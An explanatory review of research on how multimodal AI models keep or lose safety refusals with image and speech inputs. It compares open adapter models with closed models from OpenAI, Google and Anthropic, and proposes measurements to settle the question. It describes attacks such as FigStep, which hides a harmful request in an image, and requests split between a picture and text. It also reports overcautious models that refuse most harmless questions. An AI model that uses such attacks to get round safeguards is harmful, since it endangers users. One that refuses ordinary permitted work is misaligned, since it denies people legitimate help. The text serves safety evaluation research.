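The closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shown nothing close to the steep drop in refusals that researchers have measured in some open adapter models. This is most likely because their developers gave them further safety training with images and speech. But no developer has published the refusal rates needed to confirm this, and at least one closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a sizeable weakness when a request was split between a picture and typed words.

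### How much open adapter models lose

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) made the clearest before-and-after measurement in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They turned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a Meta language model with extensive safety training, into an adapter model by training it on a public collection of captions and conversations about pictures. They first removed every example that a text classifier or an image filter flagged as unsafe, so that harmful training data would not explain the result.

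They then repaired the model in two ways, using safety examples that included images. The table shows the results.

| | Harmful answers, typed requests | Harmful answers, requests with images | Harmless typed questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 10.4% | not applicable | 68.0% |
| After image training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed into the image training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
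| Safety training after the image training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Image training alone raised the rate of harmful answers to the same typed requests from 10.4% to 54.4%. The 96.2% rate for requests with images is less directly comparable because those tests used different requests. The model also refused far fewer harmless questions, so image training seems to have made it more compliant in general.

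Adapter models vary a lot in how many refusals they lose on typed requests. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied adapter model, with the language model it was built from. The share of plainly harmful typed requests that drew no refusal rose only from 3.3% in the language model to 6.5% in LLaVA. For MiniGPT-v2, built from the same Llama 2 model that Lee, Kim and colleagues used, it rose from 0% to 19.0%. Removing harmful examples from LLaVA's training data lowered its rate only to 5.8%.

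LLaVA is much more likely to answer harmful requests unsafely when a picture accompanies them. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless picture that it did not need in order to answer. The model answered unsafely 61.5% of the time with the picture, 56.9% with a blank image, and 1.9% with no image.

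Liu and colleagues also found that the refusals were still in the network. They measured how a meaningless image shifts the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes from its input, and corrected for that shift:

corrected state = state with image + α × (state with text only − state with meaningless image)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The correction cut the rate of unsafe answers to requests with the original images from 61.5% to 3.2% without retraining. The images had apparently moved the model away from the states in which it had learned to refuse. A developer who finds a gap of this kind may therefore be able to close it with fairly little effort.

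Some finished adapter models show no sign of lost safety on typed requests, although Lee, Kim and colleagues call that loss inevitable during image training. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 630 harmful typed requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, and to several models built on it. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 98.1% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's version with vision, to 98.7%. Bagel and Tar-7B, which can also produce images, responded safely to 51.4% and 66.0%.

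Alibaba's safety training is a plausible reason for the difference, since Peng, Xu and colleagues class Qwen2.5-VL as safety-trained but not Bagel or Tar. Qwen2.5-VL's final score doesn't show whether refusals fell during image training and then recovered, and the same is true of every closed model's score.

### Open and closed models on the same prompts

The 2024 study *Red Teaming GPT-4V* tested GPT-4V and five open models on 1,445 harmful questions. Its most informative image attack is FigStep, which puts the harmful request in a picture and leaves only a harmless instruction in the typed text. Under this attack, Llama Guard flagged 0.07% of GPT-4V's answers as harmful, while the rates for the open models ranged from 14.5% for Qwen-VL-Chat to 36.0% for MiniGPT4-7B. The other two image attacks give a less fair comparison because the researchers used MiniGPT4 to design the distorted pictures.

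An open model can give many harmful answers without having lost any refusals. MiniGPT4 was built from Vicuna-7B, which had no dedicated safety training and gave harmful answers to 11.0% of the plain typed questions. MiniGPT4 gave harmful answers to 9.7% when there was no attack. It was therefore about as unsafe as Vicuna-7B on ordinary requests, and much of the gap between MiniGPT4 and GPT-4V reflects refusals that MiniGPT4 never had.

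Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4o and MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, on simple questions about pictures and on typed versions of the same questions. MiniCPM's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.5% with typed prompts to 7.3% with images, a statistically significant increase, while GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% for both. This is the most direct evidence that a closed model can avoid a loss of refusals seen in an open one, although the test covered only one model of each kind and only easy prompts.

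The results differ on harder prompts. For *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 1,226 descriptions of harmful text and wrote three requests for each, seeking the same result through different inputs. They tried to make each part of a request look harmless on its own. The table gives the share of answers that three AI models judged harmful.

| | Typed | Image to text | Image and text combined |
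|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 26.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.7% | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3% | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| Show-o | 15.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5 was much safer than the open models, but it was the only model in the table whose rate of harmful answers rose when a request combined an image with text. The open models already answered so many typed requests harmfully that adding images could not raise their rates much. On these prompts, open and closed models differ more in overall safety than in how much safety they lose with images.

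Some open models also look safer than they are because they understand prompts poorly. Show-o scored zero for image-to-text requests, but its average risk rating was exactly 1.00, on a scale where 0 is a refusal and 1 is a harmless answer. It apparently refused nothing and failed to produce anything harmful. Röttger and colleagues found the same problem on their prompts, where an average of 28.5% of the open models' answers were safe only by accident.

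Qwen2.5-VL's 48.7% for typed requests is also hard to reconcile with the 98.7% safe responses that Peng, Xu and colleagues measured. The prompts probably explain most of the difference. Many of their requests were openly harmful, while *UniSAFE* avoids wording that a simple filter would catch. A model can keep refusing blatant requests even if it refused few subtler ones to begin with.

### Three explanations for the closed models

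There are three ways to explain why closed models refuse so many image and speech requests:

- **Kept:** refusals learned from text worked for the new inputs from the start.
- **Restored:** those refusals initially failed with the new inputs, and further safety training repaired them.
- **Hidden:** the model still fails to refuse, but filters around it block the requests or the answers.

The explanations differ in the refusal gap they predict at three points. The relevant early checkpoint is a saved copy of the model that has had safety training on text but none on images or speech.

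| | Early checkpoint | Finished model, filters off | Product, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Restored | Large gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Hidden | Large gap | Large gap | Small gap |

All three predict the same result for the product, which is what most outsiders test. Suppose a model refuses a share m of harmful image requests, and a filter catches a share f of the rest. The product then stops

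1 − (1 − m) × (1 − f)

of them. A model that refuses 60% with a filter that catches 95% of the remainder stops 98%. So does a model that refuses 90% with a filter that catches 80%. The product's score is the same, but the first model depends far more on its filter.

The developers' disclosures fill only part of the table:

| | Early checkpoint | Finished model, filters off | Product, filters on |
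|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, images | One printed example | 97.2% of illicit-advice requests refused, apparently without filters | 100% of screenshots refused |
| GPT-4o, speech | No score for ordinary harmful requests | Nearly equal scores for text and speech, filters probably off | No score |
| Gemini 1.0, images | Text safety examples "ineffective" | "Notable improvements", no rate | No score |
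| Claude 3, images | No score | 97.9% and 99.2% harmless, if filters were off | The same scores, if filters were on |

No row gives matched refusal rates for typed and image inputs at two different points, the minimum needed to tell the explanations apart with confidence.

### How much the filters do

Outsiders can get some idea of how much a filter contributes to refusals, because a blocked request often returns an error instead of an answer. *UniSAFE* separates these blocks from refusals the model wrote. When the requested output was text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini 2.5's came from the system around it. GPT-5 also refused more often overall.

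*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models decline requests, found a similar contrast on about 200 prompts. Google's service blocked 19 of them before Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer. OpenAI's service blocked one for GPT-5 and none for GPT-4o.

These counts make it unlikely that filters cause most of the refusals by OpenAI's recent models, at least through the developer interface. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4V, because OpenAI described a dedicated filter for text in images for that model. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* partly credits input filtering for the model's resistance to distorted images, since those attacks left the harmful question in plain typed text. Outsiders would also miss a filter that replaced the model's answer with a stock refusal, because the refusal would look like the model's own.

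The counts show that filters matter for Gemini, but they do not show that the filters hide a weakness specific to images. *UniSAFE* also found system-level blocks on typed requests to Gemini. The filters did not hide the weakness with split requests that Pan and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Does joint training prevent the loss?

The argument for joint training is that a model that learns to refuse a request in text should also refuse it in an image. If that is right, closed models trained jointly would have kept their refusals without extra work.

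At least one closed model, Gemini 1.0, had a similar problem to open adapter models, since its text-only safety examples did not work for requests with pictures. Lee, Kim and colleagues saw much the same in an adapter model built from the language model Tulu-2. Safety training on text alone cut harmful answers to typed requests from 64.7% to 40.9%, but harmful answers to requests with images fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on examples with images lowered that rate to 14.0%.

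GPT-4o's transfer from text to speech is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks, because clean speech is close to text and the model's safety training included audio. Joint training may not be necessary for this result either. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gave two open adapter models, Phi4 and Qwen2, the same prompts in text and speech. Phi4's answers were slightly more toxic in speech, and Qwen2's were slightly more toxic in text. Other open speech models have done far worse, so an adapter design can lead to a gap between text and speech but doesn't always.

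GPT-4V can't settle the question, because OpenAI disclosed too little about its design.

In the broadest test, Li and colleagues studied ten open models, six adapter models and four that their developers call natively multimodal. Adding a harmful picture to a harmful typed request lowered the refusal rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points in the adapter models and 2.2 in the native ones. When the typed instruction was neutral and only the picture showed the harm, the average refusal rate was 68% for the adapter models and 61% for the native ones. The groups are small and the models differ in size and training, so the native models may not really be worse, but they show no sign of the advantage that the argument implies.

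Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. They set individual neurons to their average activity on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. For typed requests, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model that had this effect, and disabling them together cut refusals by 9 to 33 points. For pictures, they found at most nine, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

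In both designs, disabling the text neurons also reduced refusals when an image was present. The models therefore seem to have one main refusal mechanism, which typed words trigger more reliably than pictures do.

Safety training appears to matter more than a model's design. Chameleon and Emu3 are open models that both process pictures and text as a single stream of tokens, the small units a model divides its input into. Peng, Xu and colleagues found that Chameleon, which had safety training, responded safely to 99.3% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for Emu3, which they do not class as safety-trained. But Chameleon's safety score is not a good target, because the model refused almost everything and scored only 24.5% on a test of ordinary questions about images.

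The adapter model DeepSeek-VL shows the same effect with less of that problem. Its base version responded safely to 33.4% of requests in which only the image was harmful. Its chat version, which had further training, responded safely to 83.3% of them and also did better on ordinary questions about images.

Joint training may still help preserve refusals because the network receives its safety training after it learns about images, so no later step erases that safety training. The builder of an adapter model usually starts with a language model that already refuses, and the image training can then overwrite those refusals.

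The repairs tried by Lee, Kim and colleagues support this explanation. When they mixed safety examples into the image training, refusals of typed requests remained weak, but safety training afterwards restored them. An adapter developer can therefore get the same benefit without joint training by repeating the safety training at the end.

### Which explanation fits each developer

**OpenAI, images.** "Restored" fits GPT-4V best. OpenAI trained the model on requests in which pictures replaced words, and published the answers that an early version and the launch version gave to the same screenshot jailbreak. It credited extra safety training and system-level safeguards, among other things, with "significant progress in refusing disallowed prompts". It gave no refusal rate for the early version, so readers can't tell how large the original gap was, or how much of the progress came from better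 refusals of every kind of request. The filter probably explains part of the 100% result for screenshots.

GPT-4o more likely kept its refusals for spoken requests than lost and regained them, since OpenAI claims that they transferred from text. But audio training could have restored them if it included enough harmful requests. OpenAI could probably have tested this, since it published an early version's scores on identifying speakers, but it gave no scores for that version on ordinary harmful requests.

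Google's Gemini best fits the description "restored, but only partly." Adding image examples helped where text examples had failed, and filters can't explain the improvement because Google tested Gemini 1.0 without them. Of the three developers, Google came closest to describing a loss of refusals and a repair. The repair was evidently still incomplete in Gemini 2.5, since Google found more violations with images than with other inputs.

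**Anthropic.** The evidence on Claude doesn't favour any of the three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers to the 400 image prompts from Röttger and colleagues, so the product probably has no large gap on simple questions. Anthropic hasn't published an early score or said clearly whether filters were active in its image test.

Open models probably differ from these closed ones mainly in how much safety training they receive for the new inputs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) says multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little dedicated training, partly because unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect. A large company can pay for that work more easily than a university group can. The results from Qwen2.5-VL suggest that open developers who do this work can avoid most of the loss of refusals on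 plainly harmful requests.

### The measurements that would decide

A developer could distinguish the explanations by testing the same requests, typed and as images, at the three points in the table. A large difference between the refusal rates for typed and image requests at the early checkpoint would rule out "kept". Testing the finished model with its filters off would then separate "restored" from "hidden". Repeating the test with the filters on, and recording whether the model or a filter stopped each request, would show how much protection each provides.

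The early checkpoint may not exist if the developer mixed text and image safety examples from the beginning. In that case, the developer could train two copies of a smaller model, one with the image examples and one without. Google already made a similar comparison for Gemini Pro's general quality on text.

Some test requests should be split between a picture and typed words, because testing with screenshots alone would have missed the weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers should also test typed requests after every round of image safety training. When Lee, Kim and colleagues mixed safety examples into image training, the rate of harmful answers fell to 3.1% for requests with images but stayed at 44.8% for typed requests, so a developer who checked only images would have thought the model was fixed.

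Every test run should also include harmless requests. The fully repaired model refused 73.2% of harmless typed questions, and its score on one of three tests of image understanding fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Lee, Kim and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 68.0% for the original language model on the same harmless questions, which would make the repaired model only slightly more cautious than the original. But *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* implies a rate of about 32% for the same original model and questions, perhaps because the standing instructions differed. Against that baseline, the repair more than doubled refusals of harmless questions.
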